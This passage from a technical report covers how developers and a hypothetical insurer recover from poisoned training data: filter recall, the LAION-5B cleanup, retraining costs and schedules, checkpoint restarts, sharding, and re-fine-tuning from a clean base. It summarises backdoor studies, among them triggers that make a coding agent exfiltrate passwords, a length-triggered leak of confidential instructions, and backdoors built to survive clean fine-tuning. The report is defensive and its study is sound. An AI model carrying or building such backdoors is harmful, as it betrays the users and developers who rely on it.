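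All of these experiments used small image classifiers, and no one appears to have repeated them on a language model's pretraining corpus. Tests with different doses of poison offer indirect evidence, because training on a smaller dose is equivalent to removing part of a larger one. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 gibberish documents planted a backdoor and 100 didn't. Removing half of 500 such documents therefore wouldn't prevent the backdoor, but removing 80% would. With 5,000 documents, removing 80% would leave 1,000, and the attack would presumably still work. The result depends on how many poisoned documents are left, which the developer can't know without knowing how many there were to begin with.

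### How good a filter would have to be

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. If a corpus contains *N* poisoned documents and the filter has recall *r*, *N*(1 − *r*) remain.

Hu and colleagues' results at different doses show roughly what a filter would have achieved against their full dose of about 500,000 documents. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare-string trigger. Each rate comes from a single training run and counts an attempt as successful if any of 32 answers is a hit.

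| Recall of the filter | Poisoned documents left | Success rate at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 90% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 99.5% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

A filter that caught 99.5% of the poison would therefore have left enough for the backdoor to appear occasionally. The backdoor appeared slightly more often with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, probably by chance, but it was real, because models trained without poison never produced the command. The table may also understate the danger, because the ordinary file path was a far more effective trigger than the rare string at the full dose, and nobody has tested it at the lower doses.

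However, even a mediocre filter that caught 90% of the poison would have cut the attack's success rate here from 20.0% to about 1%, which is much more encouraging than the results for image classifiers.

Few filters come near 99.5%, and their recall varies widely from one kind of poison to another. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an ordinary quality classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text a language model predicts poorly, set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.80% of one set of poison and none of another, because the model predicted the poisoned examples better than the clean ones.

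*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes a more promising approach. Even if an attacker makes each poisoned example look normal, the examples still have to push the model in the same direction, which tends to leave patterns across the dataset, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated images. The TraceGuard filter ranks examples by several such patterns and removes those that rank highly on more than one. In 19 tests it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison. At that rate, it would miss 8,000 of 500,000 poisoned documents. It also depends partly on comparing images with text, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a text-only corpus. The researchers also found that it missed some attacks designed to evade it.

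Small fine-tuning sets are easier, and *GradSentry* reports catching all of the poison in several of them.

Filters with high recall also tend to remove more clean data. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would remove 10 million from a corpus of a billion. At TraceGuard's average rate of 5.4%, it would remove 54 million. Losing 1% of the text probably does the model little harm, unless the filter disproportionately flags a particular dialect or subject.

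The bigger problem is that nobody can check the filter's decisions. Suppose 500,000 of the billion documents are poison, and a filter has 99.5% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would flag about 10.5 million documents, and roughly one in 21 of them would be poison. If only 250 of the billion were poison, about one in 40,000 flagged documents would be. The developer would have to delete everything flagged without reading most of it, and might never learn whether there had been an attack.

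### Choosing what to rebuild from

Since filters are so unreliable, the developer may do better to start with data that is less likely to contain poison.

The strictest choice is to use only trusted sources. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring them and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Excluding everything else would leave very little to train on, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of FineWeb. That might suit a small specialised model, but it would probably make a general assistant much worse. Graf and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as removing readers' comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Removing comments seems an obvious step because it takes little work and closes a route that an attacker can use on thousands of sites without owning any of them, though it does nothing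 about poison on the attacker's own website.

Openly licensed text is not necessarily safe, because a licence determines only whether the developer may use a document, not whether the document is harmless. Wikipedia, for example, is openly licensed, and Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison it. Open licensing does improve security indirectly. An organiser who is free to redistribute the text can publish the files themselves, with hashes, so expired domains are no longer a problem and outsiders can inspect the data. Attackers can also inspect it and rehearse against the published filters, although Graf and colleagues' comments did not benefit significantly from rehearsal.

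A dated snapshot is a better option if the developer knows roughly when the attack began, because text collected before then can't contain the attacker's poison. The snapshot must be a stored copy of the text, because a list of links becomes less safe with age. In 2022, 6.48% of the images in a dataset from 2010 were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% for one of the LAION lists released that year. The developer would also need another source for recent events, and the snapshot could still contain poison from an attacker who started before it was taken.

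Comparing snapshots of the same page could also reveal comments added between crawls, as Graf and colleagues propose. But innocent comments are added all the time, so this would work better as one signal among several than as a reason to delete a page.

The last option is to rewrite the corpus. Some developers already use a language model to rephrase untidy web text in cleaner prose, and this can destroy a trigger by accident. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and measured how much survived:

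| Poison | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% (trigger), 70.0% (harmful content) |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting works very well against strange strings but badly against poison in ordinary language. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose with a file path as the trigger. Nobody has tested whether it would survive rephrasing, but a model that rewrites a technical document while preserving its meaning might well keep both the path and the command. The rewriting model also has to be free of backdoors, or it could add new poison.

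A developer should probably combine these measures, since the number of poisoned documents left seems to matter so much. If three independent measures each let through 10% of poisoned documents, 500,000 would become 500. But the measures are unlikely to be independent, because a well-written, plausible document from an established website would tend to get past all of them.

### How long cleaning took for LAION-5B

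The best-documented clean-up of a very large dataset targeted illegal content rather than backdoors. LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images with captions, published by the non-profit LAION. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 working links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day (LAION, 2023). It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, 255 days later, on 30 August 2024.

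LAION's (2024) log of the work shows where some of the time went. LAION could not lawfully or safely look at the images, so it needed lists of hashes from organisations that track such material. The first batch in the log is dated 20 February 2024 and the last 24 April, more than four months after the withdrawal. The two main child-protection organisations together supplied about 16 million hashes. LAION compared the lists with hashes of its own images and found 2,236 matches, although it believes that many of the matching links no longer worked.

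Nearly all the known material had scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of how unsafe an image was, so LAION also deleted every entry above that score whose caption contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every match. For a stricter version of the dataset, LAION lowered the threshold and deleted 176 million.

LAION had already computed hashes of its images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' research, to prevent anyone from substituting different ones. Because the abusive images had been there from the beginning and had not changed, the hashes could reveal them only once other organisations supplied a list of known bad files to compare against.

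A developer cleaning up after a backdoor would have no such list. The attacker probably wrote the poison for that attack, so no outside organisation would have seen it before. The cleanup could therefore take longer than eight months, though a developer with more staff than a small non-profit, a known trigger and legal permission to read its own data might finish much sooner.

Cleaning the dataset also left models already trained on it unchanged. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face by the time the cleaned version appeared.

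## What full retraining costs in compute, time and disruption

Once a developer has a corpus it trusts, one line of arithmetic gives a rough price for training on it:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, *N* counts only those.

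An H100, the Nvidia chip in most published cost estimates, can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, training a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,700 chip-hours. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is 18 days on 10,000 chips.

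In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, the smaller model would cost about $4,600 to $5,900 and the larger one $12 million to $15 million. The larger model would cost so much more because it has 17.5 times as many weights and trains on 150 times as much text.

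### How long real runs took

Real runs take longer than this. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, gives the chip-hours for a model close to the smaller case. Apertus, an open Swiss model, has the same numbers of weights and tokens as the larger case, and its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the chip time for its main run. The larger model in the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on Dolma 3, is between them in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time for the whole family.

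| Pretraining run | Weights | Tokens | Chip-hours by the formula | Chip-hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LinMix*, largest model | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 730,000 | 1.05 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | about 6 million |

All three runs took 28% to 43% more chip time than the formula predicts, though not all for the same reason. Olmo 3's chips ran at almost exactly the assumed speed. At that speed the run should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, so roughly a quarter of the time went on crashes, restarts and other interruptions. Apertus's chips, a related Nvidia design, performed only about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 1.95 to 3.25 × 10¹⁴ for the model's successor, depending on the phase of training. Those phases covered about 2 trillion tokens in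 104 segments, so training stopped and restarted every seven hours on average.

Some of these problems are hard to foresee. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) traces instability in the original Apertus run to slow file storage, a faulty graphics driver and a bug in one of Nvidia's software libraries. The 6 million chip-hours don't include failures, downtime or the slow early period. Now that the system works, its engineers think they could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That would take 8.8 million chip-hours, twice what the formula gives, and cost $24 million at the lower H100 price.

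Small models are far cheaper to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-weight model trained on consumer graphics cards for no more than $5,090. An organisation with a small specialised model may well find retraining simpler than arguing about whether a repair worked.

The most capable models are the most expensive to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI found that the duration of the largest training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish ahead.

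Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance roughly threefold each year, so matching a two-year-old model might now take about a ninth of the original compute. A developer whose older model was poisoned would probably use its cleaned corpus to train a successor instead of recreating the old model.

### Experiments, post-training and the wait for chips

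Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. Across the Olmo 3 family, Morrison and colleagues counted 1.49 million chip-hours for final runs and 6.85 million for development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

Retraining should cost much less than building the original model, because the developer already knows its recipe. At $2.74 per hour of chip time, the Olmo 3 family's final runs would cost about $4 million, and the final runs and development together about $23 million. A developer that removed a few thousand documents and repeated everything else would pay close to $4 million. If it dropped most anonymous web text, it would have to find a new balance of sources, which takes a lot of experimenting. Experiments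 used 97.5% of the chip time for Olmo 3's mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining.

Preparing the corpus can take more computing than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026) trained small models entirely on text written by other models. Generating the text took 10,804 chip-hours and training took 4,936, including development work. A developer that has a language model rewrite its web text to destroy triggers might need a similar amount of computing, although rewriting differs somewhat from generating text from scratch. The developer should also check which model wrote any synthetic data it already has, because it has to discard and regenerate anything written by the poisoned model or a closely related one. Producing Olmo 3's synthetic data took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip.

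Post-training takes less compute than pretraining, but is less predictable. Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, on 256 chips each, then spent half a day choosing and checking the result. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable equipment. They say they have to repeat such searches for the right settings with each new base model, because the theory is too weak to predict them.

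The compute needed for post-training also depends on the type of assistant. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, needed about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 7,000 for the ordinary assistant. During reinforcement learning, its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that adjust the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time waiting for those answers. Even so, post-training took less than a tenth as long as training the base model.

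The developer then has to repeat its safety and capability tests, since the old results are for a different model. Some tests need people as well as computing power, particularly those in which experts spend weeks looking for harmful behaviour.

Retraining can't start until the developer has chips. A large company could take them from another project, which delays that project. A smaller one has to rent, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for capacity that year and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. The October prices suggest the market has eased, but a price for one chip-hour doesn't show that anyone has 4,096 connected chips free for three months.

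### What happens to everything built on the old model

Retraining the base model breaks every adapter trained on it. Training from a new random start produces different weights, and adding the insurer's old adapter to them would give unpredictable results. The insurer and every other customer that fine-tuned the old model have to train their adapters again.

Users who never fine-tuned anything will notice differences too. Training twice with the same recipe produces different models, as Hu and colleagues found when they repeated theirs. The new model may match the old one on benchmarks and still misinterpret a prompt that the insurer's staff spent months refining. It may refuse different requests, or format a claims summary in a way that another program can't read. An organisation with good tests of its own will find most of these problems before release, but other organisations will learn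 about them from complaints.

Full retraining also means redoing paperwork. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and a new model trained on a new corpus needs new versions of both. The insurer may also have internal approvals or an auditor's report that name the old model.

If the old model's weights are public, the developer can withdraw the official download but can't recall the copies. People will keep using compressed versions and merged fine-tunes, often under names that don't include the original's.

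### When regulators order deletion

US regulators have sometimes forced companies to delete models because the training data was improperly obtained, though not because it was poisoned. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which it accused of misleading users of its photo storage app, Ever, about face recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos from accounts that users had closed. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a newer model that used no photos from the app. The deletion therefore probably disrupted its business much less than it would have if the company had started training a replacement only after the order.

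In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and also to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders required the companies to delete the models, not repair them. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) quotes similar draft guidance from Britain's data regulator, which said that erasing someone's data might be impossible without "retraining the model... or deleting the model altogether". A company under such an order, like the owner of a poisoned model, needs an inventory of everything derived from the data, including what it has passed to others. The orders are little guide to the price of replacing a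 model, though, because the models were small and specialised compared with a modern language model, and the companies were not required to build new ones.

### A schedule for one case

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 the developer of the insurer's base model confirms that "silver teapot" came from the model's pretraining data. The model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the developer can get 4,096 chips. The dates below are illustrative.

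| Dates in 2027 | Work | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January to 26 March | Clean the corpus, test the changes on small models, book chips | Assumed; far less than LAION's 255 days, because the developer knows the trigger |
| 29 March to 26 June | Pretraining | The Apertus engineers' estimate of 90 days |
| 28 June to 16 July | Post-training | About nine days for Olmo 3 32B, with extra time for a larger model |
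| 19 July to 13 August | Backdoor, safety and capability tests; new documentation | Assumed |
| 16 August to 24 September | The insurer and other customers retrain adapters and test their own systems | Assumed |

The whole process takes almost nine months, and pretraining is only about a third of it. With 10,000 chips and a perfect run, the developer could cut pretraining to 18 days, but the insurer would still wait more than six months for a working assistant.

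The worst outcome would be to find in August that the new model also answers "silver teapot" in German. A trial run on a small model is a sensible precaution, but a cheap one could easily miss the problem. If the developer trains a 4-billion-weight model on a sample of 100 billion tokens, or 1/150 of the corpus, the sample would contain only one or two of any 250 poisoned documents that remain. Training the same model on all 15 trillion tokens would take 250,000 chip-hours and cost about $690,000. Even then, a clean result would be only mildly reassuring, because Hu and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to keep the backdoor.

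Testing the main run as it proceeds is probably more worthwhile. Every few weeks, the developer could copy a checkpoint, give the copy a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and test it with the known trigger. The fine-tuning matters because a pretraining backdoor can be much weaker without it. These tests could prevent weeks of wasted training, at least for a trigger the developer already knows.

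### Restarting from a clean checkpoint

A developer can sometimes avoid retraining from scratch by loading the last checkpoint from before the first poisoned batch, removing the poison from the rest of the data, and continuing training from there. It needs a log of which records entered training at each step, and a checkpoint that includes the optimiser state (the running averages that training uses to decide how far to move each weight). It also has to identify the first poisoned record correctly, because if it misses an earlier one, the checkpoint may already contain the backdoor.

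In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tested how exact such a restart can be. The software logged the order of the records, the random seed and the learning rate for every small batch. To remove some records, it went back to a checkpoint and repeated the training with blanks in their place. For comparison, a separate run kept the unwanted records in storage but gave them no influence on the weights. The two runs produced identical values for all 2,775,208,960 of the model's weights, and identical optimiser states.

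The log for that model took up only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But the developer must start keeping it before the attack, and the exact results came from training on a single chip with fixed software. A large run on thousands of chips may not be as repeatable. Exact repeatability hardly matters for removing a backdoor, because a restart on clean data is just as clean even if it doesn't exactly match another run. It would mainly help an outside auditor who wanted to repeat the removal and compare the results.

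Restarts save very little when the poison is scattered. If *m* poisoned records fall at random through a single pass over the data, the first one arrives on average about 1/(*m* + 1) of the way through. Even with a checkpoint at the perfect moment, the expected share of training to repeat is therefore

*m* / (*m* + 1)

On average, removing one record means repeating half the run, and removing 20 means repeating 95.2% of it. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, the share is 99.6%, so restarting partway would save less than two hours of the 18-day run on 10,000 chips. Abdullah X found a similarly small saving in practice. When the unwanted records were a random 5% of the data, repeating the training took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

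Restarting from a saved checkpoint is much more useful when the poison entered late in training. Olmo 3 32B spent about 44 days on main pretraining, then a day and a half on mid-training and about a day on training to handle long documents. If an attacker had poisoned only the mid-training data, the developer could restart from the end of main pretraining and finish in about 12 days instead of 56. But developers tend to train on general web text first and save selected data for the end, so a restart saves the least time when the poison entered in the stage that outsiders can most easily target.

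### Splitting the training data into shards

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training is a way to prepare in advance for removing training data. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, who published it in 2021, divided the training data into separate shards and trained a model on each. The system answers a question by combining the answers of all the models, for example by a vote. Each shard is divided into slices, which its model learns one after another, with a checkpoint saved after each. *MobText-SISA* (2025) explains that when someone finds a bad record, the owner discards the checkpoints made after that record entered and retrains only the affected model.

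With 50 equal shards, removing one record means retraining at most a fiftieth of the system. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) measured the trade-off between retraining time and accuracy on small classifiers. On a forest-type dataset, increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026 seconds, while accuracy fell from 71.99% to 70.60%.

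Scattered poison is a problem here too. If *m* poisoned documents land at random among *S* shards, the expected share of shards with at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵐ

If 250 poisoned documents are distributed randomly across 50 shards, an expected 99.4% of the shards will contain at least one, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. With 200 shards, the figure is 71%. Keeping all the pages from one website in the same shard would help against an attacker who owns a few sites, but not against one who leaves comments on thousands of sites.

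Splitting the data might instead stop some backdoors from forming. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 50 shards, each model would train on about five, and in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. This is speculation, because those experiments used single models. An attacker who knew about the shards could also supply more poisoned documents.

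Sharding is impractical for large language models. Splitting 15 trillion training tokens among fifty models with 70 billion weights each would leave only 300 billion tokens per model, and every answer would take 50 times as much computing as with a single model. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that more shards also tend to make the combined system perform worse. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods "rarely practical" for modern language models because they need special training systems and extra storage. Sharding makes more sense for fine-tuning, where each shard can have its own adapter on a shared base model. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to make models forget data, lists several methods of this kind.

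Other methods, such as certified removal, avoid full retraining whenever they can. For each deleted record, the owner makes a quick approximate correction to the weights and updates an upper bound on the accumulated error, retraining from scratch only when that bound gets too high. Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can design training records whose deletion raises the bound as fast as possible, triggering the full retraining the method was meant to avoid. They demonstrated this only on simple linear models, but an owner that relies on quick corrections should also plan for full retraining.

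## Keeping the base model and repeating the fine-tuning

If the tests trace the silver-teapot records to the insurer's own claims conversations, the insurer can train a new adapter on the same base and avoid a nine-month full retrain.

For this remedy, the insurer needs good evidence that the base is clean, an untouched copy of it, and records showing which data went into which fine-tune. The evidence is the hardest to get. If a fresh copy of the base passed the earlier tests for "silver teapot", both as released and after a little fine-tuning on trusted records, that is good evidence that the base doesn't have this backdoor, but it is only weak evidence about any others. It is probably enough to go ahead, since the insurer already faced the risk of other backdoors in the base and a new adapter doesn't increase it.

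### The procedure

1. Confirm the base. The insurer compares the hash of every file, including the chat template, with the one the developer published. A new adapter would leave any Lazarus-style edit in place.
2. Withdraw the poisoned adapter, along with any merged or compressed copies, keeping one copy offline as evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, advises keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. Removing the adapter from that registry makes it harder for someone to redeploy it by mistake.
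3. Quarantine the whole fine-tuning dataset in storage that the training system can't read.
4. Build a new dataset, starting from nothing and adding only records that pass the checks. Deleting bad records from the old dataset is riskier, because anything the reviewers overlook stays in. The assistant's own recent conversations are a poor source of replacements, since the poisoned model wrote half of each one.
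5. Train a new adapter on the untouched base.
6. Test it with the known trigger, with ordinary claims messages and with requests it should refuse.
7. Release it in stages, first to a few claims handlers and with few permissions, and keep a safe earlier version ready.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) also recommends rolling back the fine-tuned model, and retraining if the incident involved training data, but it gives less detail on how to do this. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data ends once a person has reviewed the suspicious records, so an organisation has to write the recovery steps itself.

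### Starting again from the base

The repeated fine-tuning should start from the base model rather than the poisoned adapter, even though the adapter already handles claims well. Training the adapter further on the cleaned data often leaves part of a backdoor behind, and that part can be large if the attacker planned for such retraining.

Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a coding agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. In a 7-billion-weight model, the ordinary version still succeeded 20% of the time after clean fine-tuning. They also tested a version designed to survive clean fine-tuning, which they made by giving the backdoored model extra training beforehand. This version succeeded 74% of the time after the fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, with one answer for each of 100 prompts. The models with the two versions each solved 9.0% of a set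 of software-repair tasks, so the owner couldn't have told them apart by these scores.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length, with no trigger phrase needed. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

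In both studies the backdoor was in the model before the customer's training began. An insurer that continues training from its poisoned adapter chooses to start from the same position to save a few hours of computing.

The new run can also start from old weights by accident, because some training programs automatically resume from the latest checkpoint they find. Starting in an empty folder prevents this. In standard LoRA, the table *B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model should behave exactly like the base before its first training step. If it doesn't, the program has probably loaded old weights.

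### What the training costs

Suppose the base has 70 billion weights. If each of the 20,000 conversations has about 830 tokens and the model trains on them three times, it processes 50 million tokens. The formula used for pretraining gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that takes about 15 chip-hours, or less than two hours on eight chips. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 300,000 times as long because there is 300,000 times as much text.

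LoRA should take even less compute because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. NVIDIA counts it at two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, which lowers the estimate to about 10 chip-hours.

The industry benchmark MLPerf includes a very similar job. NVIDIA's *Llama 2 70B LoRA* says the job trains an adapter of about 55 million weights, or 0.08% of the base, to summarise government reports, using 19,466 examples. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark* lists the June 2026 results. Spheron's *LLM Fine-Tuning Cost 2026* gives prices for a job using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen base to save memory. Spheron rents out chips, so it has an interest in making fine-tuning look cheap. A Spheron case study describes a 12-person startup that fine-tuned all 72 billion weights of a model in February 2026.

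| Job | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, all 70 billion weights | 15 | $40–$51 |
| Formula, LoRA | 10 | $27–$34 |
| MLPerf, LoRA on a 70-billion-weight model, eight chips (Wccftech) | 0.75–3.8 | – |
| QLoRA on a 70-billion-weight model, one H100 (Spheron) | – | $20.10 |
| Startup, all weights of a 72-billion-weight model (Spheron) | 2,496 | $3,897 |

The benchmark times make fine-tuning look faster than it usually is. Chip makers tune these runs carefully, several of the chips are much faster than an H100, and timing stops as soon as the model reaches a set quality. Using more chips shortens the run but uses more chip time in total. NVIDIA finished in 24 seconds on 512 chips, which comes to 3.4 chip-hours, compared with 0.75 on eight chips of the same kind.

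A smaller job allows a closer check because Spheron gives the amount of text. Training an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model on 51.2 million tokens cost $2.76. The formula gives one H100-hour, or about $2.74. The match is this close partly by luck, because Spheron used a cheaper consumer card.

The startup's bill is a warning that the insurer's estimate could be too low. The startup used eight chips for 13 days, spending three days searching for good settings, nine days training and one day on final validation. At the assumed speed, the nine days of training would have covered nearly 6 billion tokens, so the job was either much bigger than the insurer's or much less efficient. But even if the insurer's job needed 100 times the estimate, it would cost about $4,000 at the lower price.

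### Where the time goes

Reading the data takes far longer than training on it. A conversation of 830 tokens is about 600 words, which takes roughly two and a half minutes to read. Reading all 20,000 conversations would take about 833 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $33,000, more than 800 times the cost of the training.

Suppose the insurer confirms on Monday 4 January 2027 that the poison came from its own data, and assigns five people to read for six hours a day.

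| Dates in 2027 | Work | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 January | Confirm the base, withdraw the adapter, quarantine the data | Assumed |
| 6 January to 12 February | Read and approve 20,000 records | 833 hours of reading, at 30 hours a day |
| 15–16 February | Train the adapter with several settings and choose one | About two hours per run on eight chips |
| 17 February to 2 March | Test the assistant and get approval | Assumed |
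| 3–23 March | Release in stages | Assumed |

Training takes two of the 57 working days, so faster chips would make almost no difference. Automatic screening could shorten the reading, and so could starting with fewer records. Five people can read 2,000 conversations in three days. If an adapter trained on those is good enough, the insurer could have an assistant back in service by mid-February and add more records later.

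The insurer shouldn't delete the records containing "silver teapot" and retrain the same day. That would be the fastest way to stop the German replies, but other records may carry other triggers. If the data logs show that all the poison came through one contractor's account, the insurer can set aside everything from that account and check the rest less closely. Without such logs, it has to treat every record as suspect.

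### Hosted models and retired versions

Many companies fine-tune a model that stays on the supplier's servers, so they can't check the base model's hash, scan the adapter or verify what a new training job starts from. They can still send the same test messages to the supplier's unmodified model and to their own fine-tune, and compare the answers. When they retrain, they should name the exact dated version of the original model as the starting point, because some suppliers also let customers continue from an earlier fine-tune. They depend on the supplier for anything else, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI says contracts must define each party's role in an incident.

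Hosted fine-tuning costs more than renting chips, but still far less than the reading. The job that cost $20.10 on a rented chip would have cost $148.48 at Together AI, according to Spheron. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* puts a LoRA fine-tune for financial tasks at $15.50 on rented chips, compared with $162 for a hosted Google model and an estimated $312 for a hosted OpenAI one.

The bigger risk is that the supplier stops offering the service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. On 14 January it shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions. An insurer using one of these models and following the schedule above would have two days to start a training job, but its data wouldn't be ready until February. The insurer also can't count on getting six months'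 notice, which is OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for these two, three months before the shutdown.

Customers can sometimes keep running a fine-tuned model after they lose the ability to repeat the fine-tuning. Microsoft sets separate end dates for training and use on its Foundry service. Customers can run fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o model until 31 March 2027, but Microsoft committed to offering training on it only until the end of September 2026. A company that discovers poisoning between those dates may have to withdraw its assistant without a replacement.

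In practice, it can either use a newer hosted model with detailed instructions and examples in each prompt, or fine-tune an open-weight model. Either way, it needs to keep its own copy of the approved dataset, because it can reuse the data with a new model but not the fine-tune.

Retirement matters much less for an open-weight model if the insurer saved the base, its hash and its chat template. If it kept the merged model but not the base, it may still be able to recover the base. Merging produces *W* + *BA*, so anyone with the adapter file can subtract *BA* to get *W*. Rounding leaves tiny errors, so the recovered base's hash won't match the original, and the errors are larger if the model was compressed after merging. A third party's copy of the base is a better choice if its hash matches one the developer published.

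### When the base is suspect

If the base model itself responds to "silver teapot" in German, the insurer can wait for the developer to retrain it or fine-tune another supplier's model. Switching is usually better because it takes weeks, while retraining takes most of a year. The insurer would have to train a new adapter either way. The extra work is mainly rewriting prompts, repeating tests and checking the new licence.

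The replacement has to be independent of the original model, and a different brand name doesn't guarantee that. Zhan and colleagues point out that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anyone who switched from Kimi to Composer because of a backdoor in Kimi's weights would probably still have the backdoor. Two unrelated models can also contain the same poison if their developers trained on the same web pages. The insurer should find out what the new model was built from and test it with the known phrase before spending time on it.

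Fine-tuning a suspect base model, even temporarily, carries another risk, because a malicious supplier can use the model to steal the customer's data. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat questions from their training data in response to a special instruction. After a customer had fine-tuned such a model on private data, the same instruction made it repeat the customer's questions. In realistic conditions, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, with only ordinary access to the fine-tuned model. Longer fine-tuning didn't stop this, and adding noise to hide individual records stopped it only when the noise made the model much less useful.

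For the insurer, those questions would be customers' messages about their accidents and illnesses. Only staff can use its assistant, which makes the theft harder. The attack relies on a common default setting that trains the model to predict users' messages as well as the replies, so training on the replies alone should reduce the risk. But if the insurer has real doubts about its base model, it still shouldn't fine-tune that model on the 20,000 checked conversations.

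### Models that learn from user feedback

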